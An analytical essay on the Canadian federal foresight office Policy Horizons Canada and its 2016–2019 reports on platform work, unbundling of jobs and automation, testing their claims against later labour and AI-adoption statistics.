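# Policy Horizons Canada on automation and the changing nature of work

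## Policy Horizons Canada and its reports on work, 2016 to 2019

Policy Horizons Canada is the Canadian federal government's strategic foresight organisation. Strategic foresight tests today's policies against several plausible futures, without assigning a probability to any of those futures. Between 2016 and 2019, Policy Horizons published a few reports on how online platforms, artificial intelligence (AI) and automation might change paid work in Canada. Its analysts also asked how these changes would affect a social safety net built around steady jobs. Employment Insurance (EI) and the Canada Pension Plan (CPP), for instance, are both funded by contributions on earnings. The 2016 reports looked 10 to 15 years ahead, to a period that began in 2026.

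### The organisation

Policy Horizons Canada writes mainly for the public service. *The Changing Nature of Work*, a short scan from 2016, describes the organisation's job as informing public servants about policy implications that might arise over the next 10 to 15 years. The organisation also trains public servants. Policy Horizons Canada (2024) includes "building foresight literacy" across the federal public service in its mandate, and has drawn up a framework of competencies to support this.

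According to SGI Network, a project that compares how well governments are run, Policy Horizons Canada began in 1997 under the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. It was then called the Policy Research Initiative, the former name given in Research Money's *Policy makers research out to academia for new ideas*. The Government of Canada's *Order Transferring from the Privy Council Office* (2006) moved it to the Department of Human Resources and Skills Development, effective 1 June 2006. That department is now Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), which is responsible for employment insurance, skills and labour programmes.

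The Privy Council Office remained involved in the work. According to *About Us*, Policy Horizons Canada reports to the employment minister through ESDC's deputy minister, who chairs its steering committee jointly with a senior Privy Council Office official. Other committee members come from departments such as Finance, Health and Global Affairs, and a few from universities and think tanks. ESDC also runs several of the programmes questioned in the reports on work.

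Policy Horizons has limited power and a small budget. SGI Network judged that Canada's government does little strategic foresight and that electoral cycles guide many of its decisions. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) put the office's core funding at $3.78 million, plus $1.5 million in temporary money that the department had provided in recent years but could not continue. The Western Standard, a regional news outlet, cited a September 2025 briefing note in reporting that cabinet had raised the budget by 6 per cent to $3.8 million, partly with transfers from other federal bodies. That is almost the same as the core funding a year earlier, so the office probably has less to spend than when it received the temporary money.

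As of late 2026, there is no public sign that the government has closed or moved Policy Horizons Canada, though the firmest evidence of its activity dates from 2025. That year it published *Foresight on AI*, the first report from an AI project it runs with other departments.

The longer 2016 report and both 2019 reports carry a notice that their content does not necessarily represent the views of the Government of Canada or of the departments that took part. Policy Horizons also declines to comment publicly on the government's policy decisions. Ideas in its reports, such as a guaranteed minimum income or a tax on robots, are therefore prompts for discussion among officials and do not show what the government intended.

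### The reports in order

The first publication, *The Changing Nature of Work*, is a three-page scan meant to alert officials quickly to what might be coming. It covers four changes: online platforms let clients hire freelancers anywhere, AI may transform or replace many kinds of job, a global labour market is forming online, and work is becoming more flexible and less secure. The scan also introduced unbundling, which means breaking a job or project into separate tasks that different people or machines can do. The idea recurs in everything Policy Horizons later wrote on the subject.

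Policy Horizons Canada's *Canada and the Changing Nature of Work*, also from 2016, is the fuller study. Its catalogue entry lists the English edition at 13 pages. The French edition, Horizons de politiques Canada's *Le Canada et le changement de la nature du travail* (2016), has 18 numbered pages, including references. The study's purpose was to explore the most disruptive changes in work and their consequences for social security. It contains six "insights" about current developments, three scenarios, eight policy challenges and an annex of assumptions that Policy Horizons thought should be replaced.

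The longer 2016 report is mainly about virtual work, meaning paid work that is found, and usually delivered, through an online platform. AI and robotics are secondary. They appear in a list of enabling technologies, in the last stages of a diagram that runs from the lifelong career to full automation, and as the cause of a job shortage that worldwide competition for online work could worsen. The report cites Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known 2013 study of automation only once, to support a sentence about self-employment. Its conclusion describes a future in which most people are independent freelancers, rather than one in which machines have taken the work. Automation became central to Policy Horizons Canada's reports on work only in 2019. It is therefore fairest to judge the 2016 report by evidence about online platforms, since evidence about AI bears mostly on the later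 reports.

*The Future of Work* followed in 2018. A team in Canada Beyond 150 wrote it. In this development programme, which began in 2017, the 150th anniversary of Confederation, early-career public servants from different departments learned foresight and related methods by working together on policy problems, so the report was partly a training exercise. It is easy to confuse with the 2019 report, *The Future of Work: Five Game Changers*, which Policy Horizons' own project team wrote.

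In June 2019 came the most ambitious study of the group, Policy Horizons Canada's *The Next Digital Economy* (2019), with 35 pages before its endnotes. Work is only one of its topics. The purpose was to help decision makers prepare for an economy in which several digital technologies mature at the same time and combine. The executive summary counts eight:

- the Internet of Things, meaning connected sensors built into objects and landscapes
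- AI
- robotics
- telepresence, which lets a person act or take part at a distant place, sometimes by controlling a machine there
- virtual and mixed reality
- advanced materials
- decentralised production, such as 3D printing
- blockchain, a type of shared digital record that lets strangers deal with each other without a trusted go-between

The body of the report adds synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms to make useful products.

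The general argument extends unbundling from jobs to production as a whole. A firm today gathers and keeps the people, machines and materials it needs. If technology makes each of these available separately and on demand, anyone can assemble them for a single order and release them afterward. Producing one item cheaply in bulk then matters less than offering many items to the same customers. Access to equipment matters more than ownership, and the digital part of any product costs almost nothing to copy. Firms in such an economy have less reason to keep permanent staff, because they can buy individual tasks from workers anywhere or give them to machines.

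Policy Horizons offered two reasons why this transition might be harder than earlier industrial revolutions. Technology that can perform a task in one sector can perform it in every sector, so displaced workers may not find similar work elsewhere, as their predecessors often did. Digital methods may also spread between countries faster than factories did, because a newcomer needs only access to them, not a large stock of capital. Both points are plausible, but Policy Horizons cited no studies to support them, and the first does not address how quickly firms in different sectors adopt the same tool.

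The analysts then considered the implications for government. They expected the early effects in services, which employ about 80 per cent of Canadian workers. Income tax becomes harder to collect when worker and client live in different countries, labour standards become harder to enforce, and gross domestic product becomes a poorer measure of welfare if many useful things get cheaper. The analysts wrote, "Social programs built for the last economy need rethinking to accommodate the next one."

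Policy Horizons Canada's *The Future of Work*, subtitled *Five Game Changers* and also dated June 2019, takes up the labour side of that argument. It has five short chapters and about fifty endnotes, and its stated purpose is to help decision makers "think through plausible futures". A game changer, in its vocabulary, is a significant shift in how people think about or do something. The five are:

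1. Work moves from long-term jobs paid by time to temporary tasks paid by the piece.
2. AI and automation could reduce employment by taking over tasks long before they can replace entire jobs.
3. AI could end the scarcity of knowledge workers and so allow jobless growth, meaning growth in output without growth in employment.
4. Digital technologies in combination could reduce the need for human intermediaries, such as brokers and bank workers, who arrange or guarantee dealings between other people.
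5. People may no longer live and spend in the place where they work and earn.

### How the analysts worked

The longer 2016 report shows the method most completely, because its chapters follow the steps. Analysts begin by looking for what Policy Horizons Canada's *Exploring social futures* (2019) calls "signals of change", which are real events or developments, often small, that could matter if they grew. They then develop insights from the signals with the greatest potential for disruption and the largest consequences for policy. Next they build scenarios, which are accounts of how the future might unfold under different conditions, and use them to find challenges that would be hard to meet with existing policy. Finally, they set out the assumptions behind current policy and replace them with ones that should hold up across several of the scenarios.

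Collective organising by digital workers features in all five steps of the report. One of the signs that Policy Horizons Canada collected was a 2007 protest by Italian employees of IBM, who objected to a pay cut by picketing the company's premises in Second Life, an online world in which people act through animated figures. Nearly 2,000 figures from 30 countries took part. Another was a vote by staff at the online publisher Gawker in June 2015 to form a union. From such cases the analysts concluded that digital workers might organise collectively despite being scattered. In one scenario, a new labour movement emerges and pushes governments and platforms into a coordinated response. The policy options include support for international organising. The annex replaces the assumption that unions are in decline and belong to the industrial age with the assumption that organising remains relevant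 but will probably need new forms.

A protest in a virtual world is weak evidence of a trend, but at that stage the method only requires a sign to be real and potentially important. The analysts looked for signs of disruption and made no comparable search for signs of stability, so their six disruptive insights don't show how likely disruption is. The scenarios have a similar limit. All three assume that virtual work spreads, and they differ in how governments, firms and workers respond to it. The replacement assumptions may well hold across those three futures, but the exercise did not consider whether they would hold in a Canada where virtual work stayed marginal.

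The 2019 reports depart further from the textbook method. *The Next Digital Economy* describes a single future in detail. In her foreword, Kristel Van der Elst, the head of Policy Horizons, asks readers to consider the challenges that may arise "if the economy evolves as described". *Five Game Changers* goes directly from each shift to its implications. Both reports drew on research, interviews and workshops with other departments and outside experts, but unlike the 2016 study, neither presents several full scenarios for comparison.

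### Foresight and forecasting

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, or how probable it is, and later events can show it to be right or wrong. According to *EDSC Innovation RH*, a staff page of Employment and Social Development Canada, forecasters try to predict the future from past data, while foresight helps an organisation prepare for a wider range of futures. Van der Elst wrote in the foreword to each of the 2019 reports that the aim was not to predict.

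Outsiders often mistake Policy Horizons' scenarios for predictions. The Western Standard, for example, wrote that Policy Horizons had "predicted" that Canadians might by 2040 be poor enough to hunt and forage on public land. Policy Horizons had called that scenario plausible but "neither the desired nor the preferred future".

Policy Horizons is partly responsible for the confusion, because its analysts sometimes used the language of forecasting. In the 2016 scan they described four changes that Policy Horizons "expects will be significant". *The Next Digital Economy* stated that workers "will experience significant pressures" and that wider wage gaps were likely. The summary of the longer 2016 report presents virtual work as likely to be part of most Canadians' working lives by 2030, but the body of the report treats this only as a possibility. The reports also repeat other people's forecasts.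 *The Next Digital Economy*, for example, includes a projection of 74 billion connected devices by 2025, which is still a forecast rather than a scenario, despite any disclaimer about prediction.

So the reports can be tested, although a scenario does not fail merely because it did not come true. They contain some factual premises, such as the statement in *Five Game Changers* that Canada was already among the largest suppliers and buyers of labour on online task platforms. If such a premise is wrong, the future built on it becomes less plausible. Dated statements, like the one about 2030, can be compared with events as the date approaches.

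The proposed mechanisms matter most for policy and are the hardest to judge. For instance, Policy Horizons argued that pay for similar tasks could converge across countries once workers everywhere bid for the same jobs online. Workers already do this on freelance platforms, so researchers can check whether pay there has converged. If it has not, that would count against the mechanism, but even if it has, researchers would still need to find out whether enough Canadians work in such markets to affect ordinary wages.

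## Jobs broken into tasks and sold online

In 2016 Policy Horizons argued that unbundling jobs into tasks, combined with online platforms, could put Canadians in competition with workers everywhere. A diagram in both of that year's publications shows how far the analysts thought unbundling could go.

### The unbundling ladder

The diagram is a ladder with nine rungs. In the short scan, Policy Horizons Canada put prices on three of them:

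1. career
2. full-time job
3. part-time job
4. contract
5. project (mean $200)
6. task (median $5)
7. microtask (median $0.05)
8. hybrid tasking, which combines a person and AI
9. full automation

Policy Horizons regarded the move from careers and full-time jobs to part-time and contract work as well established. Online platforms made the next three steps in breaking up jobs practical, because a client can now find, pay and dismiss someone for a very small piece of work at almost no cost. A microtask, such as tagging a photograph, can take a few seconds.

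A few expensive projects can pull a mean far above the typical price, so the drop from $200 to $5 may exaggerate the difference between an ordinary project and an ordinary task. The price per piece is also a poor guide to hourly pay, which depends on how fast the worker finishes each task. A worker paid five cents per microtask would have to finish 145 an hour, or about one every 25 seconds, to earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

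Pay was low on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known market for microtasks. The scan cites a 2011 law article by Alek Felstiner that gave an average wage of US$1.25 an hour. *Five Game Changers* cites a 2018 study of 3.8 million tasks on the same platform, which found a median of about US$2 an hour, with 96 per cent of workers earning less than the US federal minimum wage. In a survey cited in the longer 2016 report, 18 per cent said they sometimes or always needed this money to make ends meet. This is good evidence of low pay, but it comes from one platform near the low end of the market and does not show what translators or programmers earn from projects and contracts.

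### From split jobs to lower wages

Policy Horizons Canada describes firms splitting jobs into tasks to cut costs. Online platforms offer these tasks to anyone with an internet connection, and more than 145 such platforms existed in 2013. Workers in countries with a lower cost of living can underbid Canadians and still gain. Policy Horizons expected many more of these workers to join by 2030 as phones became cheaper and machine translation improved, and telepresence might add physical work such as surgery, mining and cleaning. If clients accept the lower bids, pay for similar work converges across countries and Canadian incomes fall over time. Firms that can buy work by the task also need fewer employees, so self-employment could become the main form of work in Canada.

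The first steps describe things that already happen, but the later ones depend on further conditions that Policy Horizons neither examined nor estimated. Wages converge only if clients regard a worker in Manila and one in Moncton as close substitutes. Self-employment becomes dominant only if most Canadian work can go through a platform, and if firms save more than they spend on dividing the work, checking it and putting it back together.

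The notes to the longer 2016 report contain evidence against convergence. One platform, MobileWorks, set its minimum pay according to the cost of living in each worker's country, which preserves the gap between countries. Upwork told the analysts that it had taken steps to keep low-cost workers from flooding its marketplace. Pay could also converge without falling to the lowest level for everyone. In the most hopeful of the three scenarios, pay for many mid-skilled workers in rich countries falls toward the middle, and governments and some platforms help them train for better-paid tasks.

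### Piecework and reputation

The first game changer of 2019 shifted the emphasis from who competes for work to how firms pay for it. Once a firm has divided a job into tasks, it can pay by the result instead of by the hour. Minimum wages and other protections that assume an employer then become harder to apply. Policy Horizons compared a barista in Canada earning a secure $15 an hour with a junior paralegal earning $10 an hour from online piecework. The paralegal's job takes more skill, but the law guarantees only the barista's pay. Policy Horizons thought such terms could spread to work outside the platforms. It was unsure what would happen to average wages, but expected a wider gap between people with scarce skills and everyone else.

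Clients on a platform seldom meet the people they hire, so they rely on scores and reviews. In 2016 the analysts expected Canadians to need fewer certificates and a stronger online reputation. This reliance on ratings gives platforms considerable power. Most keep their own private ratings, so a worker who leaves may have to start again, and one unfair review can keep a worker from getting future jobs. The analysts suggested a kind of credit bureau for reputations, where workers could challenge errors. A good rating might also slow wage convergence, since a client may pay extra for a proven worker. Policy Horizons doubted this, and gave the example of a platform worker who goes unpaid because cheaper bidders in India win the work despite the worker's excellent reputation.

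*Five Game Changers* also warned that Canadians might feel pressure to join rating systems run from abroad that judge people on grounds Canadian law forbids. Its main example was Sesame Credit, a Chinese scoring service with 520 million users in 2017, which draws on credit history, behaviour and personal relationships. But Sesame Credit is not a labour platform, and Policy Horizons did not identify one that scored workers so broadly. The concern that workers cannot contest their ratings or take them to another platform is better supported.

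### What the platforms reached

Much of the urgency in 2016 came from growth figures, most of them from a 2015 World Bank study of online outsourcing. About 48 million people had registered on online work platforms by 2013, but only about 4.8 million were active. The analysts put participation at under 1 per cent of the Canadian workforce, relying on a single researcher, Panos Ipeirotis. Freelancer, one of the largest marketplaces, had more than 240,000 registered users in Canada. If one in ten was active, as on platforms generally, it had about 24,000 active users there.

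The report also misdates a forecast. Its text gives 2015 as the year analysts expected 112 million registered workers, but its chart gives 2016. The chart's date fits growth of 33 per cent a year, which would raise the number from 48 million in 2013 to 64 million in 2014, 85 million in 2015 and about 112 million in 2016. The text also gives 2015 for market revenue of US$4.8 billion, which may be a year early too. It then cites a forecast of US$46 billion by 2020. At 33 per cent a year, US$4.8 billion would have grown to only US$15 billion to US$20 billion by then, so the two revenue forecasts either disagree or cover different markets.

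Freelancer's staff hoped to grow from about 16 million users to a billion within ten years, which required growth of roughly 51 per cent a year. Freelancer's *Annual Report 2025* lists 87.5 million registered users, less than a tenth of the target, after growth of about 18 per cent a year. Clients had posted 25.3 million jobs in total, fewer than one for every three registered users, so many accounts have probably never produced any paid work.

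The business has weakened since. The value of transactions across the group rose in the first half of 2026, but mainly because of its payment-holding and freight services, according to Freelancer's *Group GMV up 30.9% to A$574.6m; revenue down 12.1%* (2026). Hill reported in *Freelancer Pairs 31% Volume Growth With Marketplace Repair Plan* that the original freelance marketplace shrank by 20 per cent.

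Upwork did better but also fell well short of its forecast. In 2015 it expected online freelancers' annual earnings to rise from US$1 billion to US$10 billion in six years, or about 47 per cent a year. The nearest available measure, the value of services that clients buy through the platform, was US$4.0 billion in 2025, according to Upwork's *Annual Shareholder Report 2025* (2026). That is 40 per cent of the target, four years after the deadline. Upwork (2026) reported 785,000 active clients at the end of 2025 and forecast growth of 4 to 6 per cent for 2026, which is too slow to transform a national labour market.

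### "Most Canadians" by 2030

The summary of the longer 2016 report makes stronger claims than the body. It calls widespread virtual work by 2030 likely, while the body calls it possible. It also refers to most Canadians, while the body refers to a large number, perhaps even a majority, who would get at least some of their income this way. The summary's phrase in the French edition is *susceptible de*, which probably means "likely" here, because a note on machine translation uses the same phrase where the English scan has "will likely".

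The press presented a possibility as a fact about the future, partly because the summary had already dropped some of the caution. The CBC's *As 'virtual work' grows, social programs may need a revamp, report argues* (15 July 2016) reported that the rapid rise of virtual workers threatened to lower wages, though it also quoted the analysts' more careful wording. BCBusiness' *Virtual work will lower incomes and threaten social security*, a news roundup that credits the CBC, said most Canadians "will get some of their income" from virtual work by 2030.

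### The American figure for temporary work

In 2019 Policy Horizons supported its claim about temporary work with a statistic from the US, where the share of workers in "alternative work arrangements" (freelancers, contractors, on-call workers and temporary agency staff) had apparently grown from 10.1 per cent in 2005 to 15.8 per cent in 2015. The economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger produced the estimate with their own version of a government survey that had not run since 2005.

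The published article, *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (Katz and Krueger, 2019), was more cautious, putting the starting point at 10.7 per cent and the end point at "possibly as high as 15.8 percent". Policy Horizons' endnote cites this article but links to a March 2016 file, which is probably the source of the 10.1 figure. The article also gives little support to an explanation based on platforms, since only 0.5 per cent of workers provided services through online intermediaries such as Uber.

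In June 2018, a year before *Five Game Changers* appeared, the US government released the results of its revived survey, which found a share of 10.1 per cent in 2017, slightly lower than in 2005. Katz and Krueger then cut their estimate of the increase from about 5 percentage points to 1 or 2 in *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (2019). Their online panel had included too many people with several jobs (13.1 per cent, against 5.2 per cent in the government's monthly survey). Correcting for this alone reduced the 2015 figure from 15.8 to 13.7 per cent. The job market was also weaker in 2015 than in 2017, and their respondents had all answered for themselves, whereas another member of the household gives about half the answers in the government survey.

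Policy Horizons also repeated a claim that 94 per cent of net new American jobs from 2005 to 2015 were of this impermanent kind. That figure depends on the same estimate and no longer holds after the revision. US tax records do show more people with self-employment income, but the growth came mainly from small, supplementary earnings.

### Gig and platform work in Canada

Canada had no good official measure of gig work when Policy Horizons wrote its reports. Statistics Canada has since helped to develop international definitions, which it sets out in *Working in the gig economy*. Its definition of gig work includes some paid employees. The most recent platform figures come from its *Labour Force Survey, December 2025* (2026). The categories below overlap, so adding their totals would count some workers more than once.

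| Measure | Whom it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employment | People who work for themselves in their main job, including business owners | 2.68 million, or 12.7% of employed people, December 2025 |
| Gig work as a main job | People with short-term jobs or tasks and no guarantee of steady work, who must take specific actions to stay employed | 871,000, of whom 247,000 were employees, late 2022 |
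| Other gig work | People who did gig work at some point in the previous year, beyond those in the row above | 1.5 million, late 2022 |
| Dependent self-employment | Self-employed people who rely on another party for much of their business and work largely under its control | 588,000, mid-2022 |
| Digital platform employment | People who earned money through a site or app that coordinated their work or managed payment | 667,000, or 2.3% of people aged 15 to 69, in the year to December 2025 |

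Self-employment is not becoming dominant. In the year to December 2025, the number of employees rose by 254,000, while the number of self-employed people fell by 28,000.

Statistics Canada counted 468,000 platform workers in 2023, 671,000 in 2024 and almost the same number in 2025. Part of the 2024 increase may come from a change in definition, because the 2023 count included only people the platform itself had paid. In 2025, 21.8 per cent of platform workers used a platform in their main job. That is about 145,000 people, or 0.7 per cent of everyone employed. The total number of platform workers would have to grow by about 85 per cent a year from 2025 to reach half the population by 2030.

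Most of this work must also be done locally, so it is not the kind that worried Policy Horizons. In 2025, 272,000 people delivered food or other goods and 184,000 drove passengers. The workforce of ride-hailing and delivery apps had already grown by 46 per cent in 2023, according to The Logic's *Gig work is booming in Canada, StatCan reports*. These workers face low pay and insecurity, but people in other countries cannot undercut them. Far fewer Canadians did text editing or proofreading through platforms, according to HRD's *Nearly 700,000 Canadians did digital platform work in 2024*. Statistics Canada advised caution with its 2024 estimate for editing, translation and data entry. Canada may well rank among the largest buyers and sellers on online task platforms, as *Five Game Changers* says, but the market is small, so a high rank does not make it important to Canada.

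Surveys probably miss some gig work. The Logic's *Documents show Ottawa feels its response to the increase in gig workers* reports that federal officials doubted existing studies measured it accurately, and Katz and Krueger found that people have trouble reporting casual work. Still, the true figure would approach a majority only if the survey missed more than nine in ten platform workers.

### Working at a distance

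Work can move away from the workplace without becoming freelance work, as happened on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Ontario Workforce Recovery Advisory Committee cites a Statistics Canada estimate that 32 per cent of Canadian employees worked mostly from home in January 2021, compared with 4 per cent in 2016. Their jobs moved online without being split into tasks or put up for bids.

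The fifth change in *Five Game Changers* is the separation of home and workplace. It reported that at least ten jurisdictions had announced incentives for remote workers. Vermont offered up to $10,000 to those who moved there, and Tofino, a small town in British Columbia, planned shared offices to attract them. Policy Horizons expected places with good schools and green space to gain and less attractive places to lose. Such towns have more reason to attract an employee with a steady salary than someone who earns $5 a task, so this competition depends more on remote employment than on gig work.

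The analysts also expected telepresence to separate physical work from its location. Their main example was the mining company Rio Tinto. Its Mine of the Future programme runs mines from one distant centre, using driverless trucks and trains, and drilling systems designed to let one operator handle several rigs. They also described "tele-grunt" services, in which an expert elsewhere would guide low-skilled workers on site through a complex task.

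If a mine is run remotely, nearby towns could lose the operators' wages to another place, and local shops and services could lose customers as a result. Mining companies might then need to offer something other than jobs to win the support of local communities, including Indigenous rights-holders. The reasoning is sound, but Policy Horizons gave no figures for any town where this had happened. It also didn't clearly separate two kinds of loss. If an operator moves to a city in the same country, the city gains the income the town loses, but if a machine replaces the operator, nobody earns that wage.

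### Where the mechanism still applies

Global platforms may still push down wages despite their small scale. In some markets work goes to the cheapest acceptable bidder, and clients on Upwork can hire from a very large pool. Pressure on pay is most likely where a client can describe the work in advance, receive it as a file and check it quickly. Transcription and data entry fit that description well, as do some translation, design and programming. The pressure is less likely for work that needs a licence, local knowledge or long familiarity with a firm.

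Wages can also fall without anyone moving to a platform. A client can use a quote from abroad to negotiate a lower rate with a freelancer in Toronto, and neither counts of platform workers nor average pay would show the effect. Canadian employees' hourly wages rose by 3.4 per cent in the year to December 2025, but that average excludes the self-employed and could hide a fall in a few occupations.

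Policy Horizons therefore identified a real risk for particular groups of workers but extended it to most of the country. To find out whether Canadian translators or designers are losing income to competitors abroad, officials would have to track pay in those occupations and separate the effect of foreign bids from the effect of software that now does some of the same tasks.

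## Automation, knowledge work and skills

Machines could reduce the demand for Canadian workers even if few Canadians ever compete for work online. In 2016 Policy Horizons took its figures on this risk from other researchers, and its analysts did not develop their own argument until 2019.

### Estimates of jobs at high risk

In a 2016 scan, Policy Horizons Canada cited estimates that 47 per cent of jobs in the United States, 35 per cent in the United Kingdom, 49 per cent in Japan, 40 per cent in Australia and 54 per cent in the European Union were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. It gave no figure for Canada. It added that experts disagreed about job losses, since many expected new jobs to replace old ones over several decades.

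The five figures are less independent than they look. Frey and Osborne produced both the American figure, in their 2013 study, and the British one. The other three are based on their method.

*Automation and Job Transformation in Canada*, a Statistics Canada study by Frenette and Frank (2020), explains Frey and Osborne's method. Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations from an American database. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 they felt sure about and labelled each as automatable or not. They then modelled how the labels related to nine features of an occupation, which measured its need for perception and dexterity, creativity, and social intelligence. They used the model to estimate every occupation's probability of automation. They classed occupations at 70 per cent or more as high risk, and these employed 47 per cent of American workers.

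Estimating automation risk by occupation treats everyone with the same job title alike, although one bookkeeper may enter invoices all day while another mostly advises clients. In a 2016 study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on what individual workers did. Based on Frey and Osborne's probabilities, 38 per cent of the American workers in the survey were at high risk of automation. After they adjusted for tasks and for the characteristics of workers and firms, the share was 9 per cent in both the United States and Canada.

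Frenette and Frank made a similar adjustment for 2,267 Canadian employees surveyed in 2016, based on how often each person did 25 tasks such as negotiating, programming or physical work. They put 10.6 per cent at high risk and another 29.1 per cent at moderate risk, meaning a probability of 50 to 70 per cent. The high-risk share was 35.7 per cent among office support workers and close to zero in most professions. Older Canadian research had put 35 to 42 per cent of the labour force at high risk, according to Wyonch (2026) in a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a think tank.

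The lower figures are better grounded, but they still depend on the same 70 labels. The adjustment also replaces each worker's original probability with a prediction based on tasks, and such predictions tend to cluster toward the middle. Part of the drop from 38 to 9 per cent may therefore be a statistical effect. Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60 per cent doubles the Canadian share to 22.1 per cent. All these studies estimate what machines could technically do. Frenette and Frank wrote of "job transformation" instead of job loss because cost, law, union contracts or customers' preferences may stop a firm from automating.

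### Automated tasks before automated jobs

For the second game changer, Policy Horizons Canada argued that it is dangerous to assume a job is safe because it is too complex to automate completely. An AI assistant can schedule meetings and prepare briefings without replacing an administrator. A self-driving truck could cover the highway while a person drives the difficult stretches at each end. Firms can also rebuild the workplace around machines. Some new grocery warehouses replace ordinary shelves with a grid of tracks from which robots reach down into bins.

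An invented example shows how this could reduce employment. Ten people in an office share the same mix of work, and software takes over 40 per cent of it. Six people can now produce the old output, so the office must increase output by about 67 per cent to keep all ten busy. In general, if software takes over a share *a* of the work, output must grow by *a*/(1 − *a*). The required growth is about 11 per cent when software takes over a tenth of the work and 100 per cent when it takes over half.

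Much of the dispute about automation is over whether demand will grow enough to preserve jobs. Suppose free software lets six people do the work of an office of ten, and customers get the whole saving. If wages are the office's only cost, the price falls by 40 per cent. Customers who spend the same total as before then buy 67 per cent more, which is just enough to keep all ten people. If wages are half the cost, the price falls by 20 per cent, the same spending buys 25 per cent more, and there is work for seven or eight. Some customers will spend more in total when a service gets cheaper, but others won't because they need only a fixed amount of it, such as one tax return a year.

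The calculation also assumes that nobody has to check the software. If checking takes a quarter of the time saved, the office needs seven people for the old output, and would keep all ten if output grew by 43 per cent. Small savings may not reduce staff at all. A clinic with one receptionist still needs that receptionist if software does 40 per cent of the work. In Policy Horizons Canada's *Horizons Talks*, a 2019 presentation, Van der Elst said that 40 to 50 per cent of public-service jobs were partly automatable. That is a share of jobs, so it gives little idea of how much work would be automated. If half of all jobs each lost a fifth of their tasks, the total saving would be 10 per cent.

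Policy Horizons described the standard economic view that people who lose work in one place may find it in another, because wages adjust, workers learn new skills, and higher incomes create demand for other goods and services. Its analysts thought that automation and gig work together might break this pattern and cause lasting unemployment, mainly because they expected the same task to disappear from every sector at once. In that case, a payroll clerk laid off by a mine could not find payroll work at a hospital.

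So far, AI has spread unevenly across sectors. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 42.3 per cent of businesses in information and cultural industries had used AI in the previous year, compared with 9.2 per cent in construction and 4.5 per cent in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. Wyonch notes that between 2025 and 2026, use did not rise in manufacturing and fell in wholesale trade. The same tools may eventually reach every sector, but if that took many years, workers would have more time to move to other work.

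Policy Horizons also saw a hopeful possibility in "centaur work", in which a person and a machine each do what they do best. Van der Elst said in Canadian HR Reporter's *Maturing tech shifting workplaces, economy* that this could improve both the quality and the quantity of work while machines took the dull or dangerous parts. In the same article, Peter Hughes, a partner at the accounting firm KPMG, called AI "no different than any other emerging technology", though he thought the pace of change was new. Firms that adopt centaur work may still need fewer people. In the invented office, the six who remain may have better jobs than before, but the other four have lost theirs.

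### Knowledge work that firms can copy

The third game changer is that a firm might copy an AI system that already does the work of accountants or analysts, at almost no extra cost, where it has usually had to hire and train more people. Van der Elst's example was a taxi company that trains an AI to drive one car and then installs it in all the others. Output could grow without new jobs, and Policy Horizons expected this to affect doctors as well as data-entry clerks. It also expected very large firms to take most of the gains, because AI needs large stores of data that few companies have.

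Copying software costs little, but each copy needs computing power to run, and someone has to be responsible for its mistakes. Policy Horizons acknowledged that rules might slow automation in regulated professions. The concern about large firms applies better to the companies that supply AI than to those that use it. A small business can now rent a leading model. Statistics Canada found that 19.9 per cent of businesses with one to four employees used AI, compared with 27.8 per cent of those with 100 or more, although these figures do not show who profits from it.

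The supporting examples were weak. The report credited Watson Health, IBM's medical AI business, with diagnosing lung cancer at 90 per cent accuracy against 50 per cent for doctors, but its source was a 2013 magazine article. In January 2022 IBM announced the sale of Watson Health's data and analytics business to an investment firm. The example of LawGeex, a company that made contract-review software, was more specific. Its program beat 20 corporate lawyers at finding problems in non-disclosure agreements, but these are fairly standard documents, and the contest did not test whether companies would hire fewer lawyers. The report also spent a full page on health-technology mergers without giving any employment figures.

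Watson Health's sale reflects poorly on one business but is weak evidence about later AI, which can do far more. The examples did not show jobless growth in 2019.

### Work between buyers and sellers

The fourth game changer is the loss of human intermediaries. Policy Horizons imagined several technologies working in sequence. A sensor detects that a machine part is wearing out, and an AI program negotiates the price of a new one. An automated factory makes the part, a driverless vehicle delivers it, and a smart contract (code stored on a blockchain) releases the payment. Brokers, bank workers, lawyers and freight agents would all have less to do, and professional associations might shrink with their professions.

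Such a system needs every step to work and every party to join. Policy Horizons cited a blockchain system that IBM and the shipping company Maersk had announced in 2017 to connect shippers, freight forwarders, carriers, ports and customs authorities. The companies later named it TradeLens, and in November 2022 they announced that they would close it because it had not achieved the industry-wide cooperation it needed to be commercially viable.

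AI can take over some of an intermediary's tasks without a blockchain or an automated factory. In an analysis, Bank of Canada staff placed travel agents and clerks in banking and insurance among the ten Canadian occupations most exposed to AI. Policy Horizons may therefore have correctly identified some of the workers at risk but misjudged which technology would threaten them.

### AI and employment in 2025 and 2026

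Policy Horizons Canada's *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025) described existing assistants such as Siri as limited to tasks that programmers had specified. It treated agents, AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves, as a future possibility. But as of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

What AI can do, how many people use it and how many jobs it has eliminated are separate questions. An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do or assist with many of its tasks. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) reports figures on exposure and job cuts. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) provides figures on workers' use of generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and Canadian HR Reporter's *How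 many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* provides those for the latest year.

| Measure | Canadian result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | About 60% of workers are highly exposed, but AI may assist about half of them instead of replacing them | Mehdi and Frenette |
| Businesses using AI to produce goods or services | 6.1% in 2024, 12.2% in 2025, 19.2% in 2026 | Statistics Canada |
| Workers using generative AI at work in the previous year | 17% in September 2024, 30% in July 2025 | Statistics Canada |
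| The same, in the year to March 2026 | 35.9% | Canadian HR Reporter |
| Businesses that cut jobs because of AI | About 6% of those using AI, in both 2023–24 and 2024–25 | Mehdi and Frenette |

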